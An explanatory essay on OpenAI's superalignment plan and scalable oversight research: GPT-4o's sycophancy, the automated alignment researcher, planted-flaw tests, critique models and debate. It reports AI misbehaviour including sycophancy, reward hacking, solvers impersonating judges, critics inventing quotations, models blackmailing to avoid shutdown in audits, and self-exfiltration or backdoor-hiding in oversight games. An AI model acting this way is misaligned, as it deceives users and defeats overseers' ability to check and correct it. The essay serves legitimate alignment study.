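In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people could use. An update that reached users on 24 and 25 April made the model flatter them, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

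OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its later, longer explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

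The company's checks before the release also failed. The update did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI counts thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success in those user trials, so it was partly testing the model with the same kind of judgement that had trained it. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that if human approval is used for both training and evaluation, the two will tend to fail together. The testers noticed something because they judged the model in a different way.

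Shapira and colleagues show that RLHF makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with a user's false belief are over-represented among its high-reward answers. They found this pattern to be common, and it changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They also work out the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep the tuned model from becoming more sycophantic than the original. Researchers can make this correction because they know about sycophancy and can measure it, but they could not do the same for a bias that nobody has identified.

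Two facts limit what the episode shows. The extra feedback came from ordinary users pressing a button, which Chandna and colleagues stress is different from feedback given by paid raters with instructions. Flattery is also not hard to recognise, and OpenAI took only a weekend to conclude that something was wrong. People could judge the behaviour once they paid attention to it, so the failure lay in how OpenAI collected and weighed their judgements.

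### Judges facing stronger models

Testing a single model before and after training provides little evidence about OpenAI's forecast, which concerns how well judges perform as models improve. One study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed came closer to testing this, using an AI judge that had no answer key. The judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, probably because a strong model's wrong answers look more like right ones. This result doesn't show whether people's judgement declines as steeply.

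People can also judge badly when they rely on a model to tell them what to look for. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced raters used written criteria to compare 100 pairs of answers. They were right 92% of the time with criteria written by people and 61% of the time with criteria written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. The sample is small, but the drop is large enough to matter for any plan that uses AI models, such as critique models, to guide human raters.

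In a 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people overlooked more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

### Fixable and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could solve, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They classified the robot hand case as tractable because the raters lacked information that somebody could have given them. Their tractable problems also include raters' harmful opinions and the danger that a few raters deliberately corrupt the data.

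They classed it as a fundamental problem that people can be misled, since a reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is good for them. They said the same of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly on an imperfect measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Two other fundamental problems would remain even if every human judgement were correct. A reward model can learn the wrong criteria from accurate ratings, and a model trained with accurate rewards can still behave badly in new situations.

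Casper and his colleagues acknowledge that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. Sycophancy, for example, appears in their review both as a result of raters' biases, which they call tractable, and as an example of how people's judgements can be gamed, which they call fundamental. The GPT-4o update fits both descriptions. OpenAI could remove that excess flattery by going back to a different mix of rewards, but that mix also relies on human approval, with whatever biases remain in it.

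None of these failures required a model smarter than its judges. The camera angle misled the people judging the robot hand, the reading model's judges didn't have the text, and the people judging GPT-4o tended to like agreement. These cases support the step in OpenAI's argument that looked least certain, from flawed supervision to flawed behaviour. If raters share a mistake and the model can produce answers that trigger it, training will tend to reinforce those answers, even if the model is neither clever nor trying to deceive anyone.

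These cases support the announcement's second premise, that people will not be able to supervise much smarter systems, less directly. In all three, somebody could see what the raters missed and correct the problem, by drawing lines on a screen, restoring the missing text or listening to the expert testers. OpenAI predicts that for some future work nobody will be able to see what the raters miss. The known cases cannot settle whether this is right, partly because somebody eventually noticed every one of these failures. But they suggest that the problem could begin well before superintelligence, on any task where a model's mistakes are hard to see and its developers have no independent way to check for them.

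## What the automated alignment researcher was to do and how it was to earn trust

OpenAI's July 2023 announcement gives few details about the automated alignment researcher. Leike filled in many of them in his interviews that summer and in a long comment on Mowshowitz's critique.

### Handing over tasks

Filan asked whether AI would replace the members of the alignment team one by one. Leike instead expected it to take over one type of task at a time from everyone on the team. The team would hand over the tasks that the models did well and concentrate on the rest.

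Leike sorted the tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine learning work, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The second is deciding what alignment research to do, for example working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to try next after finishing a paper. He thought there was a lot of this second kind of work because alignment was "still so vague and confusing" and experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

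Leike expected the AI industry to automate the first group whether or not OpenAI took part, so his team's job was to make a capable system trustworthy enough to use for alignment research as soon as one existed. The team was not trying to train a better machine learning researcher, although Wiblin told him on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many people had read the announcement that way. Leike replied that such a system would not particularly help alignment compared with the rest of AI research.

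This division is not entirely clean. Leike also told Filan that his team's job was to automate the second group of tasks, and a model that learns to choose good experiments can use that skill outside alignment too.

Trust matters more for an automated alignment researcher than for most AI assistants, because a power-seeking system could recommend alignment methods that look sound but make it, or a later system, harder to control. Leike called this "bad faith alignment research".

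Filan suggested that a good researcher has to plan towards distant goals, which would make an AI version more dangerous. Leike thought the system would not need such goals. People could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a paper, and combine the results using a general recipe. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that has a language model split a goal into steps and work through them, already did something similar.

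Filan objected that even choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that people could put the project's broader aims into the system's instructions. In training, they would reward a suggestion if it looked promising, without waiting to see whether the project succeeded, so the system would never learn to pursue a result years away.

This keeps the reward short-term, but it relies heavily on human judgement. If raters reward research proposals that look promising, training can make the proposals more persuasive without making them better, as happened with the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

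### How much faster research could go

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the share of work left for people limits how much output can rise. If a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 99 of them, people can finish 100 projects in the time that one used to take. Output can rise at most 10-fold with 90% automation, 100-fold with 99%, and 1,000-fold with 99.9%.

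These limits assume that the shares measure working time. If the 1% of tasks left to people are also the slowest ones, the gain is smaller. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that decisions requiring research taste took up only a very small part of his team's research time, which gives some reason to think this problem is manageable. The limits also leave out the time experiments take to run, and a large training run usually lasts months.

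Above all, they assume that nobody spends time checking what the AI has done. If checking a piece of work takes a fraction c of the time that a person would need to do it, the limit becomes

1 / (h + c × (1 − h))

| Share of work people still do | No checking | Checking takes 0.1% of the time | Checking takes 1% | Checking takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10-fold | 9.9-fold | 9.2-fold | 5.3-fold |
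| 1% | 100-fold | 91-fold | 50-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 500-fold | 91-fold | 9.9-fold |

If people need a tenth of the original time to check each piece of work, output must rise less than 10-fold, however much of the research AI does. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz gives the example of a paper that takes 1,000 hours to write and 10 hours to evaluate. Checking then takes 1% of the original time, so automating 99.9% of the research could raise output at most about 91-fold.

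To get the 1,000-fold gain, people would have to leave most of the research unread. Wiblin asked whether a single person overseeing a million AI workers might lose touch with what they were doing. Leike agreed that this was the problem his team had to solve. He proposed automating much of the checking too, for instance with critique models, which point out flaws in another model's output. The amount of useful research would then depend on how far people could trust the AI checkers.

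### Why "roughly human-level"

Leike wanted a system about as smart as the best human alignment researchers. He called it a minimal viable product, a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. When he began working on alignment, he had thought the task was to align a superintelligence directly, and he had no idea how. Aligning something about as smart as himself seemed much more achievable.

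He also argued that human-level ability would be enough. If the smartest people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI system as smart as they are should be able to do so too. If they could not, every other plan that relied on human researchers would also fail. This is a good argument against waiting for a system smarter than people before handing over research, but it doesn't show that the problem has a solution or that anyone would find it in time. The AI adds speed and numbers, since a company can get more automated researchers by buying more chips.

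The other reason for the target was safety. Leike wanted to compare how good a model was at alignment research with how good it was at causing harm. He was particularly worried about a model's ability to lie consistently enough to withstand questioning, and about "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's computers by breaking through security or persuading an employee to help. He wanted to measure these abilities directly, and hoped that models would become very useful for research before they became good at escaping.

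Mowshowitz doubted that developers could hit such a narrow target. In his comment, Leike replied that language models were moving through the range of human ability relatively slowly. He put GPT-4 at about the level of "a well-read college undergrad", better than some people and worse than others at many short tasks. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research if they were aligned enough.

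Leike could also accept a less capable system than OpenAI knew how to build. An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. A company that sells a chatbot can accept only a small tax, because customers may move to a more capable rival. The automated researcher would not have to compete for customers, so its tax could be larger. Even if breaking its work into small steps or giving it feedback at every step made it less efficient, adding copies of it would still cost far less than hiring more people.

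The tax had to be limited, though, because the researcher had to keep up with AI progress elsewhere. Leike thought it reasonably likely that AI would start to improve itself very quickly. In that case, he told Filan, automated researchers might have to do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. He expected automation to help alignment more than other AI research, because far fewer people worked on alignment and it had more to gain from extra workers. Whether it did would depend on how companies divided their chips between the two.

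### The bootstrapping loop

Leike did not expect the first automated researcher to start on superintelligence. Its task would be to find out how to align the next model, which he called "GPT-N+1". The plan was a loop:

1. People align a model that is about as capable as they are.
2. The model looks for better ways to align a somewhat more capable successor, and people check its results with the help of other AI tools.
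3. Developers use the best of these methods to train the successor, and test whether it is sufficiently aligned.
4. The successor takes over the research, and the process repeats until it reaches superintelligence.

Wiblin's listeners were nervous about relying on a solution proposed by AI. Leike said it was "really oversimplified" to imagine pressing a button and doing whatever the system recommended. His team would examine the results, publish them and ask other researchers whether each idea was good. He wanted people to keep some control even when they could no longer understand everything the systems were doing.

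Leike answered critics who found the plan circular by comparing it to writing the first compiler, a program that translates code into basic instructions a computer can carry out. Nobody could write the first compiler in its own language, because there was nothing to translate it. Programmers would write a very simple compiler directly in basic instructions, then use it to translate a better version written mostly in the new language. Similarly, people would have to align only the first automated researcher by hand.

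The comparison shows that a simple tool can help build a better one, but it is less reassuring about hidden faults. A compromised compiler can insert the same back door into every later version it translates, even if the code that programmers read is clean. A misaligned automated researcher could pass a flaw to its successors in much the same way.

Mowshowitz had compared the loop to a game of telephone, in which each system aligns the next and errors accumulate. Leike replied that people can use an idea from one model without passing that model's flaws on to the next. Suppose a model trained with RLHF suggests a change to RLHF that leads to fewer made-up facts. People can then go back to the model as it was before RLHF and train it with the improved method. The first trained model has contributed only an idea, and people still do the aligning.

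This reply works as long as people can tell whether the idea is good. It weakens as AI takes over the evaluation too, which it would have to do for output to grow 1,000-fold.

Leike wanted the team to know the techniques after two years, with mostly engineering left to do, and to have the researcher mostly built after three. The researcher would then have had about a year to solve the problem that no human knew how to approach. In 2023 the team had already tried training GPT-4 on alignment data and asking it for help, but it wasn't smart enough to be of much use. Leike planned to try again with each new model.

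Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, asked how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said one sign would be how well it could align GPT-5. Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to judge progress on superintelligence this way, since the project was based on the idea that current methods would stop working. Leike accepted that a well-aligned GPT-5 would not show that superintelligence was under control, but he pointed out that methods meant for a human-level researcher must first work on some weaker model.

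In the same interview with Filan, Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within four years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Leike's estimate had no deadline.

### Keeping training and validation apart

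The loop depends on the third step, in which developers decide whether a model is aligned enough to trust with research. Leike divided his methods into those that make a model more aligned and those that measure how aligned it is. He wanted to keep the second kind, validation, out of training. A model trained to pass a particular test may learn only to pass it, and developers can then tell little from its score about how it would behave elsewhere.

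Some methods could serve either purpose. Developers might train one model with AI-assisted human feedback, and another by supervising it on easy tasks and relying on it to generalize to hard ones. Leike suggested having the two models check each other's answers. Disagreements would show people which answers to examine, but agreement would be weaker evidence because two models that learned from the same text might share a fault.

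Interpretability was Leike's main candidate for validation. A model would fail if researchers found signs inside it that it was planning to deceive them. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers should not just train the signs away, because this would probably make the interpretability tools useless. Training would reinforce any change that hid the signs, including changes that left the plan intact.

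Mowshowitz thought that even searching for problems and fixing them would have this effect, since the remaining problems would be the ones the search could not detect. Leike replied that this depends on how much pressure developers apply. He gave the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers had chosen image-recognition models by their scores on the same ImageNet test for years, which had measurably inflated the scores, but the test was still useful.

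He also described a way to limit the pressure by restricting how much developers learn from the interpretability team. If developers submit one model a week and learn only whether it passed, they receive at most one bit a week, or 52 a year, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. They would learn far more about the tools if they trained a new model every day and kept whichever settings the team seemed happiest with.

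The limit makes it hard to learn how a test works, but it does not prevent a model from passing by luck. Suppose that a test catches 90% of misaligned models, and that developers submit a slightly different misaligned model every week. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes within ten weeks, although the developers receive no more than ten bits. What they do after a failure therefore matters. Leike wanted them to find and correct the part of the training process that had caused the problem, which is safer than making small changes until a model passes.

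### Searching a model's behaviour and internals

OpenAI planned to automate two searches, and its May 2023 work on explaining neurons was an early attempt at one of them, the search for anything suspicious in a model's internals. Researchers ran text through GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4, and recorded how strongly each neuron, or single unit of the network, responded. They showed these records to GPT-4 and asked it to describe what each neuron was responding to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's responses to new text, and the researchers scored the description by how accurate those predictions were.

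The researchers did this for all of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons. One neuron responded to subjects related to Canada. No company would have hired people to describe so many neurons by hand. Leike saw the project as a glimpse of what automated alignment research might be like.

The method was far from useful as a test of whether a model could be trusted. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short description of one often misses a lot. The evidence for the Canada neuron was also only a correlation. To confirm the description, Leike said, researchers would have to write new passages about Canada and similar subjects, then edit them and see whether the neuron's response changed as expected. The score was only GPT-4's approximation of how a person would judge the description. OpenAI could have run the method on GPT-4 itself, but Leike thought the explanations were not yet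 good enough to justify the cost.

He did not think the plan depended on interpretability, because researchers might be able to align a model by studying its behaviour alone. He also could not see how fully understanding a model's internals would by itself align a superintelligence. But developers can record every number inside a network and change any of them, so he thought it would be "crazy" not to try interpretability.

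The automated search for bad behaviour had advanced much further by January 2026. Leike had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described its automated auditing in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers give an AI auditor a scenario to investigate, such as one where the model under test will soon be shut down unless it harms people. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave, and a third model judges the resulting record. Leike called this very imperfect, but the best overall measure of alignment available.

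By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly within six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the two models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike said that other tests and users' impressions showed the same trend.

A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic saw early signs of this and examined its models' internals to estimate how much it affected their behaviour. While developing Opus 4.5, the company found that one set of training data was causing much of the problem and removed it. The finished model was less aware of being tested, and it also misbehaved less. If awareness had been the main reason for the good results, reducing it should have made them worse. Leike concluded that awareness had some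 effect but explained little of the progress, though he could not speak for other companies' models.

This is roughly what the 2023 plan called for, with one search used to check the other and developers correcting the cause of a problem. But Anthropic did not keep the two kinds of method strictly apart. Leike wrote that automated auditing had been useful in deciding how to make the models more aligned, so the company was partly using the same measure to improve its models and to judge them. It also created training data to stop behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Such behaviour then fell to almost nothing in tests, which shows that the training worked on a known problem but is weaker evidence about problems that nobody has thought to test for.

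Leike wrote that these methods worked partly because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Once people no longer could, he said, it would be like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

### Testing the tests with misaligned models

OpenAI's plan included deliberately misaligned models because a search that finds no problem is reassuring only if it would have found one that existed. Wiblin compared these models to the fruit flies and bacteria that biologists study in the lab. The team would only try to detect the misaligned models, not repair them.

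Leike did not want to create a dangerous system in the process, so the team would give the model a harmless secret goal, such as persuading someone to say a certain phrase or running a command that does nothing. They would train it to pursue the goal only when it thought nobody was looking. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting inside and shaking the owner's hand. Researchers could easily measure whether the model had succeeded.

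Researchers could also learn from how much help a model needed to get past their tests. If it needed little, the tests were too weak. If it needed a lot, an ordinary model would be unlikely to get past them by accident. Leike thought lying consistently was difficult, because a model that deceives people only some of the time, or admits it when asked, is easy to catch.

Mowshowitz objected that developers most need to detect kinds of misalignment they did not expect, perhaps in a system smarter than the one doing the checking, and that a good record on planted examples could give them false confidence. Leike asked in reply whether AI would not at least have an advantage in finding problems that researchers had trained it to plant, and said he expected evidence on this soon. His reply does not fully answer the objection, which is about problems nobody has planted.

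Even for planted problems, a few successes prove little. A method that catches all of 20 misaligned models could still miss about one in seven models of the same kind, because a method with that miss rate would catch 20 in a row roughly 5% of the time. The results are most useful when a method fails, because one that misses a flaw its own developers planted is clearly not ready to certify an automated researcher.

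In 2026, Leike wrote in a footnote to *Alignment is not solved* that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart as the original. He did not say whether Anthropic's audits would catch it.

### What would count as solved

Leike worried more about not knowing how aligned a system was than about how to improve it. He thought nobody would want to release a model that everyone agreed was dangerous. He was more concerned about a capable model that was probably safe but that a few experts still doubted, when the company could earn perhaps a billion dollars a week by releasing it. The experts might ask for another week, and then another, as the pressure to release grew. A reliable measure of alignment would settle such disputes.

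OpenAI said in footnote C of the announcement that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. Leike explained that people easily convince themselves they have done a good job at something they care about. He promised outside experts a "mountain of empirical evidence", including data and code they could examine. He also wanted independent auditors, and said his own team could not fill that role because it was part of OpenAI.

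Mowshowitz also worried that people would believe the alignment problem was solved when it was not, and build a superintelligence. He thought this was the surest way to get everyone killed. He had bet against the team on a prediction market that the team's own verdict would settle. He described this as largely a bet in the researchers' favour, because he trusted them not to fool themselves.

The standard in footnote C is sensible but vague. OpenAI did not say how many researchers had to agree, or what evidence should persuade them. Experts in 2023 disagreed even about how hard alignment was, so some might never be satisfied and others might accept too little evidence.

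OpenAI also wrote in the footnote that, if the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped the findings would let the company and the wider community "plan appropriately". Leike told 80,000 Hours that if AI became very powerful before alignment was ready, the leading companies would have to get together, put more resources into the problem and perhaps slow down. His team would publish everything it had tried, so that others could reach their own conclusions. The team could not stop a release itself, because OpenAI's board had the final say.

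By early 2026, the community was not convinced. Leike himself described superintelligence alignment as unsolved that January. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, makes the same judgement, although its author considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* lists robustness against deliberate attacks among the problems researchers have not fully solved.

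## Using AI to help people judge AI

OpenAI's first proposed fix for RLHF was to give the human judges an AI assistant. In the simplest case, one model writes code, a critique model comments on flaws in the code, and a person checks the comments. Leike told Filan that people are "notoriously bad at finding bugs in code" but can easily confirm a bug once a critique has pointed it out.

In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user asked ChatGPT for a program that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's location began with "/safedir". The critique model flagged this as insecure because a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. Someone who would never have thought of this attack can quickly see that the comment is right, because they only have to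 check one claim rather than search the whole program for mistakes.

A critique model only helps with flaws that it finds and mentions. Leike also noted that people may disagree about whether something is a bug if the user's request was vague.

### Recursive reward modelling and debate

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and his colleagues proposed in 2018, people judge an AI's work with the help of an AI assistant, and their judgements train the next system. That system may be a better assistant, and the process repeats with harder and harder work. At every stage, the assistant's comments have to be easier to judge than the work itself.

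By August 2022, OpenAI had trained a model to summarise books, which also helped people judge the summaries by summarising each chapter. It had trained another model to back up its answers with quotes and links from the web. The company warned that using AI to help people judge AI could amplify even subtle biases or weaknesses in the assisting model.

Debate is a related method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that a true answer will be easier to defend than a false one, because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. They often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong.

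### Planting flaws

Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers are already known. In a 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did much better than the assistant did alone or than they did without it.

Leike found such experiments interesting, but he did not want to depend on an expert answer key. Experts are sometimes wrong, and alignment researchers disagree so much that he did not think their answers could settle what good research is. Their time is also scarce and expensive. He had found that people receiving help need some knowledge of the subject. When his team asked people who could not program to use an assistant to find problems in code, they "didn't even know how to ask the right questions".

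He preferred a randomised trial with planted flaws:

1. Take a response, such as a program. It does not have to be perfect.
2. Make a copy with a subtle flaw that people would find hard to spot.
3. Pick one of the two versions at random and show it to a person, with or without AI help.
4. Compare how often aided and unaided people find the flaw.

The researchers only need to know that the altered copy is worse than the original. They can show some people the original to check whether the assistant merely makes people more suspicious. Suppose unaided people report a flaw in 40% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals, while aided people report one in 70% of the altered copies and 40% of the originals. The aided group catches more flaws, but its false alarm rate is also 30 points higher.

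Leike eventually wanted models to plant the flaws, since their flaws would be closer to the ones AI systems would produce on their own. People would then check the stated reason each altered copy was worse.

The same material can show whether a model's critiques leave out flaws that the model can detect. Researchers first train the model as a discriminator, which classifies responses as sound or flawed. They then have it write critiques. The discriminator-critique gap is the share of planted flaws the model detects as a discriminator minus the share its critiques mention. If a model detects 80% of planted flaws but its critiques mention only 50%, the gap is 30 points. In about 30 of every 100 flawed responses, the model can detect a flaw that its critique does not identify.

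Leike thought a large gap would be very worrying. A small one would be some reassurance against hidden malicious code. If one copy of a model can plant such code, another copy should be able to recognise it, and a small gap suggests the second copy would report it.

This assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model knows. Leike thought it should, because the training can adjust every part of the network. In a simplified case where a single neuron holds the knowledge, each example could rule out half of the remaining candidates, so about 19 examples would be enough to find it among GPT-2's 300,000 neurons. Leike stressed that real networks do not work like this. The gap also leaves out flaws the model cannot detect. If the model detects half of all flaws and names every one it detects, the gap is zero, but the other half still get through.

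### OpenAI's trials of critiques

OpenAI had already tested part of this idea on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In half of the cases, participants also saw eight critiques from a model trained to imitate human critiques. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws and took about as long as they did without it.

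People might have found more flaws only because they believed bad critiques. To check, the researchers had some people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Other people found this flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the aided critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest.

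Saunders and colleagues measured the discriminator-critique gap in a slightly different way. A model wrote two answers and, acting as a discriminator, chose the better one. The researchers compared that choice with the one the model's critiques supported after people had checked the critiques. On summaries, the discriminator made better choices, and the gap was about the same size in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques led to better choices. Some of the gap may not be hidden knowledge. For example, the discriminator might recognise a careless writer's style and mark down a summary without having found anything wrong with it.

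Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their critiques improved even faster. This is encouraging for OpenAI's plan, although the researchers had no strong reason to think the pattern would hold generally. The task was also fairly easy for people, who took at most about ten minutes.

McAleese and colleagues, who belonged to the Superalignment team, later studied critiques of code. Their paper appeared in mid-2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team. They paid contractors to hide bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and then to rate critiques of those programs. Since the contractors knew where each bug was, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. The researchers used RLHF with these ratings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4.

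CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. When the code contained mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using its critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

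People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing some of its false or trivial complaints. So even in 2024, on short programs, the people found few serious bugs that the AI had missed. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the aided judgements would write better code, which is the method's ultimate purpose. They also did not know when to add a second round of assistants, or whether critiques would work for that.

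### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine learning papers and added a subtle methodological flaw to each, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A flaw might leak test data into training or give one method an unfair advantage. Models had to choose the sounder of the two versions. They scored a point only if they chose correctly whichever version was presented first, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

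Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Even a perfect judge might score below 100%, because human reviewers estimated that only 86% of the items were valid. The researchers had also removed items that were easy for other models. Models often chose the flawed design because it was more specific or closer to common practice. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in only one order, its explanation had usually identified the flaw, so a model can identify a flaw and still choose the wrong design when the order is swapped. The test had no human judges, so it shows how well an assistant might do this work, not how much it would help people.

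In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had many pairs of models play four games and fitted lines to the results. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where a 400-point lead means people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

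| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | What the weaker model tries to do | Weaker side's estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win the argument | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among the villagers and eliminate them | Find the hidden player | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide malicious behaviour in a program | Notice it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Stop the escape | 9.4% |

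Debate has a far higher success rate than the rest, but at this gap its judge does hardly better than a coin flip, which would succeed 50% of the time. The estimated success rates are even lower for stronger systems.

These figures account for oversight in several steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, much as in OpenAI's bootstrapping loop. Shorter steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 66% chance. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game, but they only ran single steps and calculated the chains from those results. The models also cheated because the researchers had told them to, and a truly misaligned system might behave differently.

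*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many good solutions the judge rejected. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its claims without checking them. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result favours Leike's simplest case over a long debate.

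Human judges have done better with debate than with a single adviser. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments little known to the public, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it at about 50%. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

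These are real improvements, but a judge who is right 58% of the time still provides a poor training signal, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Most of this work is still experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

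### Critiques that merely sound right

In 2023, Filan questioned the whole approach because training a critique model has the same weakness as RLHF, which can reward answers that only sound good to people. Developers might accidentally train the model to write "pseudo-critiques" that only sound right. People who relied on it would then get better at finding things that seem like problems, and pass this mistake on to the next assistant.

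Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things to work out about scalable oversight. He proposed measuring it by testing whether judges with AI help caught the deliberately misaligned models his team planned to train. Filan replied that the discriminator-critique gap has the same weakness if the discriminator has only learned what looks like a flaw. Leike said people could check the reason an altered version was worse. He conceded that this was not truly "ground truth", but thought several such checks could make researchers very confident.

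Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and had a weaker Gemini model judge its answers without an answer key. With no critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. After 30% of the training, about 90% of its answers contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic.

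The researchers then added a critic that earned more reward the more often the judge rejected an answer. The solver no longer showed these tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak as training continued, whereas without a critic it fell. This matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

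The critic behaved much as Filan had feared. With no word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. They think that fooling the judge is probably the default result of such training. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Early in training it often admitted that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

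So training with a critic can work better than training without one, even if the critic learns to mislead the judge. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a judge can redo a calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect where there is no clear right answer, as in much alignment research.

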